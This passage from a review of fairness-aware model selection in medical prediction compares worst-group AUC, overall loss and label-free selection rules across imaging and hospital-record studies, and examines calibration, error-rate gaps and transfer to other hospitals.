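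DFR, which retrains only the last layer of an ordinary model on a group-balanced set, appeared to improve results for both groups on all seven validation sets, but it did so on only two of the seven test sets. Across the 12 methods other than RandAugment, both groups gained in 22 of 83 test results and both lost in 39. A developer who picked one of these methods because no group seemed to lose on validation data would often have harmed at least one group.

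### Different rules for the baseline and the method

Tan and colleagues used DTO only for the ordinary models, so their results mix the effect of each method with the effect of the rule used to select its models. The "without harm" procedure can also pass over a candidate that is better for both groups, so the fairness methods may have produced better models for the worst-served group than the ones in the results.

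The procedure also has a built-in advantage because it searches for candidates that beat a fixed baseline on the validation set. With 100 to 200 candidates, some would do so by luck. A useful control would be to train a second batch of ordinary models with new seeds and put them through the same procedure. If these models also appeared to gain on several datasets, their gains would show how much of a method's apparent success comes from the search.

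Another mismatch arises when a study chooses its ordinary model by overall AUC, as many developers do, but chooses the models from a new fairness method by worst-group AUC. Estimated from the figures in Zong and colleagues, the average worst-group AUC of the ordinary models would be about 1.0 point lower than under minimax Pareto selection. GroupDRO, ODR and LAFTR would then appear to raise worst-group AUC by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 points on average. When ordinary training uses the same rule as the fairness methods, all three lower it by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

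Results on a single dataset can be even more misleading. On COVID-CT-MD, with patients grouped by sex, the ordinary model had a worst-group AUC of 69.5 when selected by overall performance and 75.3 under minimax Pareto selection. Six of the ten fairness methods beat 69.5, but none beat 75.3. The dataset is too small to show which methods work, but a paper based on it could have reported six successful methods or none, depending on how it selected the baseline.

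Using the same selection rule for every method removes this problem, but it still doesn't show whether an improvement comes from the rule or the method. Separating the two requires four results, one for ordinary training and one for the new method under each rule. Zong and colleagues report three of the four for SWAD. They don't report SWAD selected by overall AUC, which would show whether worst-group selection still helps once the training method is better.

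## Hospital-record experiments that found little gain

Worst-group selection has looked less useful for hospital models that estimate a patient's risk from records of diagnoses, drugs and lab tests than for the image models Zong and colleagues studied. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested it on five prediction tasks alongside several fairness methods. Almost nothing they tried beat ordinary training on all patients with the model chosen by overall loss.

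### Five tasks and the approaches

Three of the tasks used STARR, a database from Stanford's hospitals, with 212,140 patients. The models used records from before an admission to predict whether the patient would die in the hospital, stay at least seven days, or return within 30 days of discharge. The other two tasks used intensive care records, with 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU. For these, the models predicted death in the hospital from the first 48 hours of lab results and vital signs. The researchers grouped patients separately by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity.

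The baseline was a neural network trained on all patients. For the STARR tasks, Pfohl and colleagues tried 16 combinations of learning rate, number of layers, layer size and dropout (the share of the network switched off at random during training). They trained each combination five times on different parts of the training data and kept the one with the lowest average validation loss.

They compared this baseline with separate models for each group, with balanced sampling (an equal share of every training batch for each group), and with selection by worst-group AUC or worst-group loss. They also tested distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the family of methods that includes GroupDRO. DRO gives each group a weight. After each batch of patients, it multiplies each weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to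 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted sum of the losses. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.1, their weights after one step with η = 1 are 0.525 and 0.475. Over many steps, the group with the higher loss gets most of the weight.

Loss is an awkward way to find the worst-served group because it depends on how common the outcome is. A model that predicted each patient's risk as the death rate of their age group would have a loss of about 0.17 for STARR patients aged 75 to 90, of whom 4.1% died, but only 0.04 for those aged 30 to 45, of whom 0.6% died. Pfohl and colleagues therefore tried a version of DRO that subtracts this baseline from each group's loss and another that replaces the loss with 1 − AUC when updating the group weights. They also tried two versions that adjust for group size.

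### The results for deaths in the hospital

The baseline model that predicted deaths in STARR had an AUC of 0.827 overall (95% interval 0.81 to 0.83), 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men.

| Group | Patients | Death rate | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–30 | 24,638 | 0.7% | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) |
| Age 30–45 | 47,177 | 0.6% | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) |
| Age 45–55 | 28,847 | 1.8% | 0.82 (0.78–0.85) |
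| Age 55–65 | 37,717 | 2.5% | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) |
| Age 65–75 | 38,555 | 2.9% | 0.79 (0.76–0.81) |
| Age 75–90 | 35,206 | 4.1% | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) |
| Asian | 30,551 | 2.2% | 0.84 (0.81–0.86) |
| Black | 8,189 | 2.0% | 0.82 (0.77–0.87) |
| Hispanic | 37,299 | 1.9% | 0.84 (0.82–0.87) |
| Other | 24,649 | 2.9% | 0.84 (0.81–0.86) |
| White | 111,452 | 2.0% | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |

Selecting by worst-group AUC raised overall AUC slightly, by 0.0067 with groups defined by age (0.0012 to 0.016), 0.0067 by sex, and 0.0072 by race and ethnicity (0.0013 to 0.016). It did not clearly improve worst-group AUC for any of the three attributes.

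Only two groups had an AUC gain whose interval excluded zero: the "Other" race and ethnicity category, which gained 0.013 (0.0025 to 0.027), and women, who gained 0.0070 (0.0002 to 0.015). Women already had a higher AUC than men, and the "Other" category was among the best served by race, so neither was the worst-served group. With 13 groups in all, one such interval could easily be due to chance, and the one for women barely excludes zero.

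The rule also made the predicted probabilities less accurate. Pfohl and colleagues measured calibration error, the average distance between the predicted risks and the rates at which patients with those risks died. The baseline's error was 0.0027 overall (0.0012 to 0.0035), but 0.0065 for Black patients and 0.0063 for patients aged 18 to 30. Only 0.7% of the youngest group died, so the typical error for that group was almost as large as its death rate. Selecting by worst-group AUC increased the overall calibration error, and it improved calibration and loss only for patients aged 30 to 45.

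The other approaches helped mainly with calibration, and only for a few groups. Balanced sampling reduced the calibration error for Black patients by 0.0035 (0.0005 to 0.0089). Separate models reduced it by 0.0030 for patients aged 18 to 30 and by 0.0027 for those aged 30 to 45. DRO reduced it by 0.0037 for patients aged 75 to 90. But when the researchers grouped patients by age, DRO also tended to lower AUC and raise loss, especially for the younger groups. These effects were largest in the version that used AUC to set the weights. DRO may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers kept the network settings that had worked best for ordinary training and tuned only the settings specific to DRO.

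The other four tasks gave even less support to the alternatives. For long hospital stays, separate models and some versions of DRO improved overall calibration but not loss. No method beat the baseline for readmission. For deaths in intensive care, ordinary training did best overall, for the worst-served group, and for each group separately.

### What the experiment can't separate

Pfohl and colleagues did not test the selection rule by itself. They selected the baseline from 16 combinations of settings. They applied the worst-group rules to 96, because they combined each of the same 16 with every pairing of three stopping criteria (overall loss, worst-group loss and worst-group AUC) and two sampling methods. A model selected by worst-group AUC could therefore differ from the baseline in its sampling, stopping point and network settings, as well as in the rule used to select it.

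The larger grid contains all the baseline's candidates, so the model chosen by worst-group AUC must have scored at least as high as the baseline on that measure in the validation set. That advantage did not clearly carry over to the test set, and noise is a likely reason. About 170 of the STARR patients aged 18 to 30 died, which would put about 21 deaths in the validation set. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.06 for an AUC of 0.73 in that group. In MIMIC-III, the same age band has 873 patients and about 49 deaths, according to Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), the preprint of the same paper. About six of those deaths would be in the validation set, and the standard error at an AUC of 0.80 would be 0.11.

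The change of measure may explain the gain in overall AUC. The baseline rule used loss, while the worst-group rule used AUC, and the study has no model chosen by overall AUC. Choosing by any kind of AUC should tend to raise AUC and let calibration worsen, since AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The gain in overall AUC was also nearly the same whether the researchers grouped patients by age, sex or race, as one would expect if most of it came from switching from loss to AUC and little from attention to a particular group. Choosing a model by overall AUC from the same 96 combinations would show how much of the gain came from the switch.

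### Why the imaging benchmark found a gain

*MEDFAIR* found a significant improvement in worst-group AUC and the hospital-record study found none, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. On the large chest X-ray datasets, the average gain in *MEDFAIR* was only about 0.003. In the hospital-record study, Pfohl and colleagues report intervals for changes in a single group's AUC that are 0.015 wide for women and 0.025 wide for the "Other" category. Their experiment was therefore too imprecise to detect a true gain of 0.003.

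The studies also used different statistical methods to compare approaches. The ranks in *MEDFAIR* favor small but consistent gains. Pfohl and colleagues calculated an interval for each difference in each task by resampling the test patients 1,000 times and comparing both approaches on the same patients. They did not rank the approaches across their 15 combinations of task and attribute, so their study can't show whether a small gain recurs.

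The large gains in *MEDFAIR* came from datasets of a few hundred scans, whereas the smallest database in the hospital-record study had 21,139 patients and about 2,800 deaths. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that benefits might appear with smaller datasets, simpler models or extreme imbalance between groups, conditions they mostly did not test.

The groups with the lowest AUC in STARR were often large. White patients had the lowest AUC by race and accounted for about half of the deaths, and men had a lower AUC than women and accounted for about 56%. A model that does badly on such a large group will also have a high overall loss, so selecting by overall loss already helps protect the group. Worst-group selection can help more when the group with the lowest AUC is small.

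The rules in *MEDFAIR* all chose from the same candidate runs, which isolates their effect better, but those runs differed only in learning rate. Pfohl and colleagues varied more settings, but all their pooled candidates for STARR were neural networks of similar design. A pool with several kinds of model might offer more choice. When Adu Bonsu compared a random forest with logistic regression on intensive care records, nine of 158 subgroups had an AUC difference distinguishable from 0.05, the minimum he had set in advance. Only one of the nine, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough for an adequate test. Logistic regression was also clearly weaker overall, so few developers would have seriously considered it.

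### Whether better data would do more

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a particular group may require data from more patients in that group, or new kinds of information that make the outcome easier to predict. They do not take their results to mean that ordinary training is enough to make a model equitable.

The case for better data rests on an analysis by Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* For each group a, they split a model's expected error into three parts:

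error(a) = noise(a) + bias(a) + variance(a).

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the recorded information doesn't determine the outcome. Bias arises when a type of model can't represent the true pattern, and variance arises from training on a limited sample. Adding patients reduces variance, and adding new information reduces noise. If two groups differ in noise, making their expected errors equal requires either additional information or more bias or variance than the best possible model has. A selection rule chooses among models trained on the same information, so it can reduce bias and variance but not noise.

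Adding patients to the training data does not always improve a model, because the extra records often come from somewhere else. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found that adding data from other sources can lower both overall accuracy and results for the worst-served group. Differences between the new patients and the original ones can cancel the benefit of a larger sample.

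Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this on intensive care records from 12 hospitals in eICU. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 training patients from another hospital, or from the same hospital as a control, and measured the change in accuracy by race. The figures below are averages for logistic regression, in percentage points. The last three columns show the results after the researchers calibrated the predicted probabilities to match the outcomes of 200 further patients.

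| Group | Best addition | Median | Worst | Best, calibrated | Median, calibrated | Worst, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

Adding new data typically had little effect and sometimes did harm. The paper concludes that combining new data with calibration also improves the worst outcomes, but its figures show this only for white patients. For the other two groups, calibration made the worst results of adding data even worse.

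The best additions look better than they are because the researchers identified them from test results. For Black patients, the best and worst changes are almost equal in size and opposite in direction, which is about what noise alone would produce. The groups were also small. At one hospital, every addition raised the overall AUC and lowered the AUC for Black patients, but only 7% of that hospital's records came from Black patients, or about 29 people in a test set of 400. Choosing a data source by one group's results therefore has the same weakness as choosing a model by worst-group AUC.

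Simple rules for picking a source hospital did not work reliably either. Tan, Shen and Chen tried choosing the hospital with the highest share of the target group, the most patients from that group, or the most similar patients. With logistic regression, none of these predicted the change in accuracy. Accuracy followed the gap between the share of patients a model labelled positive and the true share. This relationship is partly built in, since the gap cannot exceed the error rate, and measuring the gap requires labelled patients from the target hospital.

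The experiment only partly tests what Pfohl and colleagues proposed. The closest match, doubling the data from the same hospital, generally improved accuracy overall and for individual groups, with some exceptions. But these models started from 1,000 patients, and extra patients should matter less for the STARR models, which trained on about 130,000. Tan, Shen and Chen did not test adding new kinds of information, which may be more promising for groups such as STARR patients aged 75 to 90. The database has 35,206 of these patients, with about 1,400 deaths, so a shortage of patients is unlikely to be the main reason their AUC is only 0.73.

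## Choosing when group labels are missing or the patients come from another hospital

Selecting a model by worst-group AUC requires knowing which group each validation patient belongs to and having validation patients who resemble the people the model will serve. Most of the X-ray and hospital-record experiments met both conditions, because the researchers split a single dataset into training, validation and test sets and had each patient's age, sex or race recorded.

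Outside research, group labels are often missing. US rules, for example, generally forbid creditors to ask applicants about race, religion or sex, while regulators still require fair lending (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020, *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*). Sometimes nobody knows in advance which groups will matter. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the clinically important groups changed with new variants, vaccination and earlier infections (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*).

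### Substitutes for group labels

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that group labels matter most for choosing a model and much less for training it. This was a problem for methods that claimed to work without labels. One of them, JTT ("just train twice"), trains a model and then a second one that gives extra weight to the cases the first got wrong. It needs no group labels for training, but researchers had used them to tune it and to decide when to stop training.

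*Change is Hard* (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and tested selection rules that need no group labels. Selecting by worst-class accuracy worked surprisingly well. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, worst-class accuracy is the share of positive cases or of negative cases that the model classifies correctly, whichever is lower. A model that often gets the rarer diagnosis wrong scores badly even if its overall accuracy is high.

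AUC has no equivalent of worst-class accuracy because calculating it requires cases of both classes. A developer who wants to select by AUC but has no group labels can therefore only use the overall AUC.

Lahoti and colleagues chose all settings by overall AUC in fivefold cross-validation, except for one version of DRO. Their method, ARL, trains a second network to find the kinds of cases on which the first makes many errors, and gives those cases extra weight. They compared it with ordinary training, with a version of DRO that needs no group labels because it concentrates on the cases with the highest loss, and with weighting people by the inverse of their group's size, which does need labels during training. The datasets were Adult (predicting income), a law school admissions dataset and COMPAS. The table gives the worst-group AUCs.

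| Training method | Adult | Law school | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| ARL | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| DRO, tuned as its inventors proposed | 0.843 | 0.638 | 0.572 |
| DRO, tuned by overall AUC | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| Weighting by group size | 0.876 | 0.772 | 0.679 |

Tuning DRO by overall AUC raised its worst-group AUC by 0.026 to 0.045. This helped the worst-served group because the original tuning had produced models that were worse for nearly everyone (on the law school data, the overall AUC was 0.662 instead of 0.709). Using group labels only for training made little difference. Weighting by group size changed the worst-group AUC of ordinary training by +0.009, −0.018 and +0.005, which fits what Idrissi and colleagues found. But Lahoti and colleagues did not select any model by worst-group AUC, so we can't tell from their results how much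 a developer loses by not having the labels.

ARL helped on two datasets but did harm on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suggest this is because the outcome labels in COMPAS are known to be noisy and the other recorded information does little to predict a person's group. A simple model correctly inferred race for 90% of people in Adult and 94% in the law school data, but only 61% in COMPAS. Part of that difference may reflect the size of the largest racial group in each dataset, since always guessing that group would be accurate where it is large.

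### How much selection without labels costs

Gourabathina and colleagues tuned many methods twice, once by worst-class accuracy and once by worst-group accuracy with every group label available. They also propose a method called MARLA, which finds cases where an ordinary model gives the correct answer a low probability. It then learns a correction to the model's scores that acts only along the few directions in which those cases vary most. The table shows worst-group accuracy on their two hospital datasets: GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute heart disease, and MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive care records. AFR retrains a model's last layer with more weight on cases the model handled badly, and CVaR-DRO trains on the cases with the highest loss.

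| Method | GRACE, no labels | GRACE, all labels | MIMIC-IV, no labels | MIMIC-IV, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| MARLA | 94.2 | 95.0 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| JTT | 67.2 | 90.2 | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| AFR | 52.7 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| CVaR-DRO | 88.7 | 88.9 | 38.3 | 76.2 |

When the researchers tuned MARLA without group labels, it lost 0.8 points on average across their seven datasets. Its largest loss was 2.2 points, on CelebA, where it fell from 85.0 to 82.8. The other methods sometimes lost far more. AFR fell by 35 points on GRACE, and CVaR-DRO fell by 38 on MIMIC-IV.

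One reason for the difference is probably that AFR and CVaR-DRO could produce worse candidate models than MARLA. MARLA's correction starts at zero, so cautious settings leave the ordinary model almost unchanged. AFR and CVaR-DRO can put heavy weight on a few difficult cases, and a poor choice of settings then makes the model worse for everyone. AFR's average accuracy on GRACE without group labels was only 58.5%.

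Worst-group accuracy may also exaggerate the loss from missing group labels. On MIMIC-IV, ordinary training and four other methods all had a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, with no variation across three runs. A model that predicted the more common outcome for every patient in the worst-served group would produce the same pattern. Its worst-class accuracy would be close to zero, since it would miss every case of the rarer outcome. A developer who selects by worst-class accuracy avoids such models and accepts more false alarms, which lowers accuracy in every group. Some of the points lost on these two datasets may therefore come from a different balance of errors rather than from missing labels. AUC would not have rewarded a model for predicting the same outcome for everyone.

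A developer may have some group labels but lack others. Gourabathina and colleagues simulated this by revealing one attribute for selection and then testing on combinations of attributes, such as age and sex together. On the CheXpert chest X-rays, MARLA's worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with only race labels, 75.3% with no labels and 75.2% with all labels.

Their results for partial labels on GRACE are harder to accept. CVaR-DRO's worst-group accuracy was 88.7% without labels and 88.9% with all labels, but with only age labels it was 47.5%, and average accuracy fell to 72.0%. The selection rule alone can't explain this, so something else probably differed between the two tests. A model with an average accuracy of 72.0% must score 72.0% or less in at least one age group, while the model chosen with all labels scored at least 88.9% in every group. Selecting by the worst age group should have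 led to the second model.

### Two results on the same bird photographs

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) weights each training image by how well it matches a reference set of validation images. On Waterbirds, the standard version uses only birds on the "wrong" background as the reference set and selects models by worst-group accuracy, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.9%. The researchers then used the whole validation set as the reference and selected models by average validation accuracy, with no group labels before the final test. Worst-group accuracy fell only to 89.3%.

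The composition of the validation set explains much of this. Birds on the wrong background make up 5% of the Waterbirds training images (240 of 4,795) but half of the validation images (599 of 1,199). Average accuracy on the validation set therefore gives the rare groups ten times the weight they would have in a random sample of the training data. The makers of the validation set built in group information when they decided which backgrounds to use. Jo and colleagues say that the balanced validation set probably helped. In CelebA, by contrast, only 182 of the 19,867 validation photographs show blond men, the rare group, so average accuracy would hardly change if a model got all of them wrong.

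In the other paper, *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) trained a simple classifier on fixed image features, then retrained it with a penalty meant to make it depend less on the background. He chose among five penalty strengths, including zero, without using group labels. His rule discarded the candidates whose validation loss was more than one standard error above the lowest, then picked the one that scored best on a measure of how much the model could tell about the bird apart from the background. In all five training runs, this rule picked the model with the lowest validation loss.

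The chosen models had higher average accuracy than the unchanged classifier (77.5% against 75.5%) but much lower worst-group accuracy (43.1% against 55.7%). The 95% interval for this 12.6-point loss is wide, from 3.7 to 21.6 points. When Mansouri used group labels to choose from the same shortlist, worst-group accuracy was only about one point higher, at 44.2%, so the shortlist probably caused most of the loss. The unchanged classifier must have been missing from the shortlist in most runs, because it would have been a far better choice for the worst-served group.

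Both papers used the same balanced validation set, so balance alone did not protect the worst group. In a related run by Mansouri with the same kind of features, the worst group was waterbirds on land, which make up 133 of the 1,199 validation images (11%). A model can lower its average loss by improving on the other 89%. Jo and colleagues had already given the rare groups much more weight in training, so their candidates may have differed less in how well they classified these birds, and choosing among them without group labels may therefore have done less harm.

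### Groups inferred from a model's errors

A developer can also try to reconstruct the groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* trains a model briefly, splits each class into an "easy" branch for images the model classifies correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest, and then trains a separate output for each branch. On validation data, it sorts images by the branch the model assigns them to and takes the lowest branch accuracy as a stand-in for worst-group accuracy. It uses this figure to tune settings, choose stopping points and decide how many times to split.

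One test of the stand-in compared how it ranked the stopping points of a run with how the true worst-group accuracy ranked them. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on colored digits, 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.71 on skin images, but only 0.43 on a set of handwritten digits in which eights were rare. Ordinary training already reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.9% on those digits, so its errors did little to identify the eights.

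The paper gives a formula for when a model's errors can be used to identify a group. Suppose 95% of 10,000 images have the usual background, and a model bases its prediction on the background 98% of the time. It misclassifies 190 of the 9,500 usual images and 490 of the 500 unusual ones. The unusual images are 5% of the data but 72% of the errors, so the hard branches consist mostly of the group that needs attention.

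Patient groups seldom stand out this clearly. If a group makes up 10% of 10,000 patients, and the model is wrong for 20% of that group and 15% of other patients, it makes 200 errors in the group and 1,350 outside it. The group accounts for 13% of the errors, only slightly more than its share of the patients. A developer who searched the errors for the worst-served group would find mostly patients from outside it.

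The researchers selected models by an AUC computed from inferred groups only for the skin images. Many of the benign lesions in that dataset have a colored patch beside them, which a model can use as a shortcut. The selected models had an AUC of 0.959 overall and 0.924 on images without patches, while models from ordinary training had 0.957 and 0.922, and differences that small could be due to chance.

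This and the comparison by Lahoti and colleagues are the only label-free tests here that report AUC. The others measure accuracy, mostly on datasets with a misleading cue that was planted or already known. They show that selection without group labels can work when a model fails a group for one obvious reason, but they give little indication of how well it would work when a model is somewhat worse for older patients for several reasons at once.

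### Models that move to another hospital

Even complete group labels describe only the patients a developer has. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether fairness at one hospital carries over to others. The final journal version (2024) is titled *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR, using four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three seeds. They then tested the models on five other datasets, including CheXpert and PadChest. They used worst-group AUC on the validation data to decide when to stop each training run.

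The fairness gap in this study is the difference in error rates between two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. For a disease, the error rate is the share of cases the model missed. For the label "no finding", it is the share of ill patients the model called healthy. Ordinary training produced gaps as large as 30 percentage points between age groups. Several fairness methods could close a 20-point gap for enlarged hearts on MIMIC-CXR while keeping a similar overall AUC.

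Models that ranked high on overall AUC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to rank high on the other collections, for every task and grouping. Fairness often did not carry over. For each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a model's fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR and its gap on the other collections. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but it was positive and below 0.5 in three combinations and negative in five. Where it was negative, the fairest models on MIMIC-CXR tended to be among the less fair ones elsewhere.

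Simple arithmetic shows why this can happen:

gap elsewhere = gap at home + rise in group 1's error rate − rise in group 2's error rate.

A developer with data from one hospital can measure only the first term. In one example, a "no finding" model trained on CheXpert had almost no gap between women and men on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of ill patients it classified as healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

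A change of hospital can also change which candidate has the highest worst-group AUC. Suppose a second hospital's equipment lowers the AUC of M1 to M4 by 0.10 in group A but not in group B. M3, which had the highest worst-group AUC at the first hospital, now has an AUC of 0.76 in group A and 0.81 in group B, while M2 has 0.80 and 0.79. M2 now has the higher worst-group AUC (0.79 against 0.76), even though the candidates still rank in the same order within each group. M3 remains ahead of M1, the choice by overall AUC, but its lead in worst-group AUC has shrunk from 0.07 to 0.02.

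### Which selection rule carried over best

Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model using only data from the original hospital. They first kept the models whose overall validation AUC was no more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then applied each rule to that shortlist and measured the chosen model's fairness gap in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping. The benchmark was an "oracle" that picked the model with the smallest gap on the outside data.

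On average, two rules led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than selecting the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Both select the model that encodes the least demographic information. To measure this, the researchers froze each trained model and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from the model's internal representation of each X-ray. One rule picks the model for which that classifier has the lowest accuracy, and the other picks the model for which it has the lowest AUC. Both rules require group labels.

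The rules make sense if a model uses age or race as a shortcut. A link between a group and a disease in one hospital's records may be weaker or reversed in another's, and a model that encodes little about the group can't rely on it. On MIMIC-CXR, models that encoded more demographic information also had larger gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the paper's five examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is limited because some demographic traits are real causes of disease, as sex is for breast cancer, and a model should then use them.

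The statistical evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the advantage of the accuracy-based rule over the smallest-gap rule, and about 2 × 10⁻¹² for the AUC-based rule. But the rank-sum test it names can't produce a value below about 10⁻²⁴ from two sets of 42 results. The researchers probably applied the test to the 1,000 resampled averages they had generated for each rule, which would make the p-values depend on the number of resamples. If so, a random resample for the accuracy-based rule had a smaller gap than one for the smallest-gap rule about 76% of the time. For the AUC-based rule the figure is about 59%, where 50% would mean no difference. The 42 combinations also overlap, since they share models and datasets, and CheXpert was the only outside collection that recorded race.

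The comparison also doesn't show which rule is best for the worst-served group. It measures the gap in error rates, which can also shrink when a model does worse for the better-served groups. The shortlist limits this only through overall AUC, so it may also remove a model that is much better for a small group, as Mansouri's shortlist seems to have done. Worst-group AUC might transfer better than the smallest-gap rule, since AUC levels carried over better than gaps did. That is a guess, because a group's AUC is less stable than the overall AUC and the worst-served group can differ between hospitals.

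*MEDFAIR* doesn't settle the question either, because its comparison of selection rules used training and test images from the same dataset. Zong and colleagues also tested models on data from a source not used in training, but that experiment compared training methods. Again, no fairness method significantly beat ordinary training.

It is safer to check the candidate models on patients from the new hospital before using one, and Yang and colleagues recommend continued monitoring afterwards. They note that the US approval process did not require a test on outside data. A local check takes many patients, because at a prevalence of 10%, a group with an AUC of 0.80 needs about 830 labelled patients of its own to bring the standard error down to 0.03. The hospital can choose among candidates only if the developer supplies several, and a developer who has already picked one by worst-group AUC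 may deliver only that one.

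## Group differences that AUC does not show

Whichever model a hospital receives, the hospital has to choose a decision threshold, the minimum score at which the model classifies a patient as positive. That classification determines who gets a follow-up scan or a treatment. Subgroup AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients within a group, so a model with the same AUC in two groups can still have different error rates in each.

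### Equal AUCs, unequal errors

At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model classifies as positive, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it classifies as positive. Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. In the example below, the scores in group B equal those in group A plus 0.2, and the threshold is 0.45 for everyone.

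| Group | Scores, condition present | Scores, condition absent | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.35, 0.20, 0.12 | 0.81 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| B | 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.72, 0.55, 0.40, 0.32 | 0.81 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Adding 0.2 to every score in a group doesn't change the order within it, so the model ranks 13 of the 16 pairs correctly in each group. But at the shared threshold, it misses a case in group A and raises an extra false alarm in group B.

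Worst-group selection can't distinguish this model from a second candidate without the offset, because both have a worst-group AUC of 0.81. Their overall AUCs differ, at 0.78 with the offset and 0.81 without it.

The hospital could also raise the threshold for group B to 0.65, which would give both groups the same two rates. One patient in group B would avoid a false alarm, but the model would miss another who has the condition. Whether group B is better off depends on which error does more harm.

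### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the condition occurs, so that about 20% of the patients with a score of 20% have it. Calibration matters when a decision depends on the size of the risk, as with a guideline to treat everyone whose risk is above 10%. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk tools in criminal justice, points out that AUC does not measure calibration.

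Suppose that candidate P is calibrated and has an AUC of 0.80 in both groups. Candidate Q has an AUC of 0.81 in both groups, but it outputs the square root of the true risk: 10% for patients whose risk is 1%, 20% for 4%, and 50% for 25%. Taking the square root doesn't change anyone's rank, so Q still has the higher worst-group AUC. A doctor who treats patients with a score of 20% or higher would treat people whose real risk is 4%. Selecting by overall AUC would also favor Q, while selecting by overall loss would probably favor P. In the hospital-record study by Pfohl and colleagues, selecting by worst-group AUC increased the overall calibration error.

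Developers can often correct poor calibration after selection by fitting a curve that converts scores into observed rates, as Kallus and Zhou did for one of their models. A single curve for everyone doesn't correct an offset that affects only one group, and a separate curve for each group requires enough cases in each.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can have different error rates in two groups. Suppose it gives every patient a risk of either 10% or 60%, and 20% of group A and 50% of group B get the 60% score. If the threshold is between the two scores, sensitivity is 60% in group A and 86% in group B, and the false positive rates are 10% and 31%. The condition is more common in group B (35% against 20%), so an accurate model has to give more of its patients a high score. Kallus and Zhou cite proofs that calibration and equal error rates generally conflict when prevalence differs between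 groups. A gap in false positive rates therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is unfair.

### Race and sex differences in 133 imaging models

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested how often groups differ in errors but not in ranking. They used 702,206 images from ten public datasets of chest X-rays, skin and the back of the eye. They took 13 public image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on these numbers for each finding, leaving the encoders unchanged. This produced 133 models, 117 of them for chest X-rays (each of nine encoders with each of 13 findings). Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of positive cases in the validation set.

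For each model, the researchers calculated the difference between the highest and lowest group result. To see how large a difference chance would produce, they resampled the test patients 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together, and corrected for the number of models tested. When they shuffled race labels among patients so that only chance differences remained, resampling patients this way found a difference in false positive rates 5% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated every image as independent.

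Only two of the hospitals, the sources of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, recorded race. The table shows the results at each of these hospitals for the 117 chest X-ray models.

| Race differences | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUC | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant difference in sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
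| Median AUC difference (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Median difference in false positive rate (expected by chance) | 0.118 (0.038) | 0.059 (0.029) |

In the median model, the false positive rate in MIMIC-CXR was 12 percentage points higher for the race group with the highest rate than for the group with the lowest. In CheXpert, the gap was 6 points. Among patients from the same hospital, with the same X-ray view and in the same age band, the difference in false positive rate was still significant in 88 models, but the difference in AUC was not significant in any.

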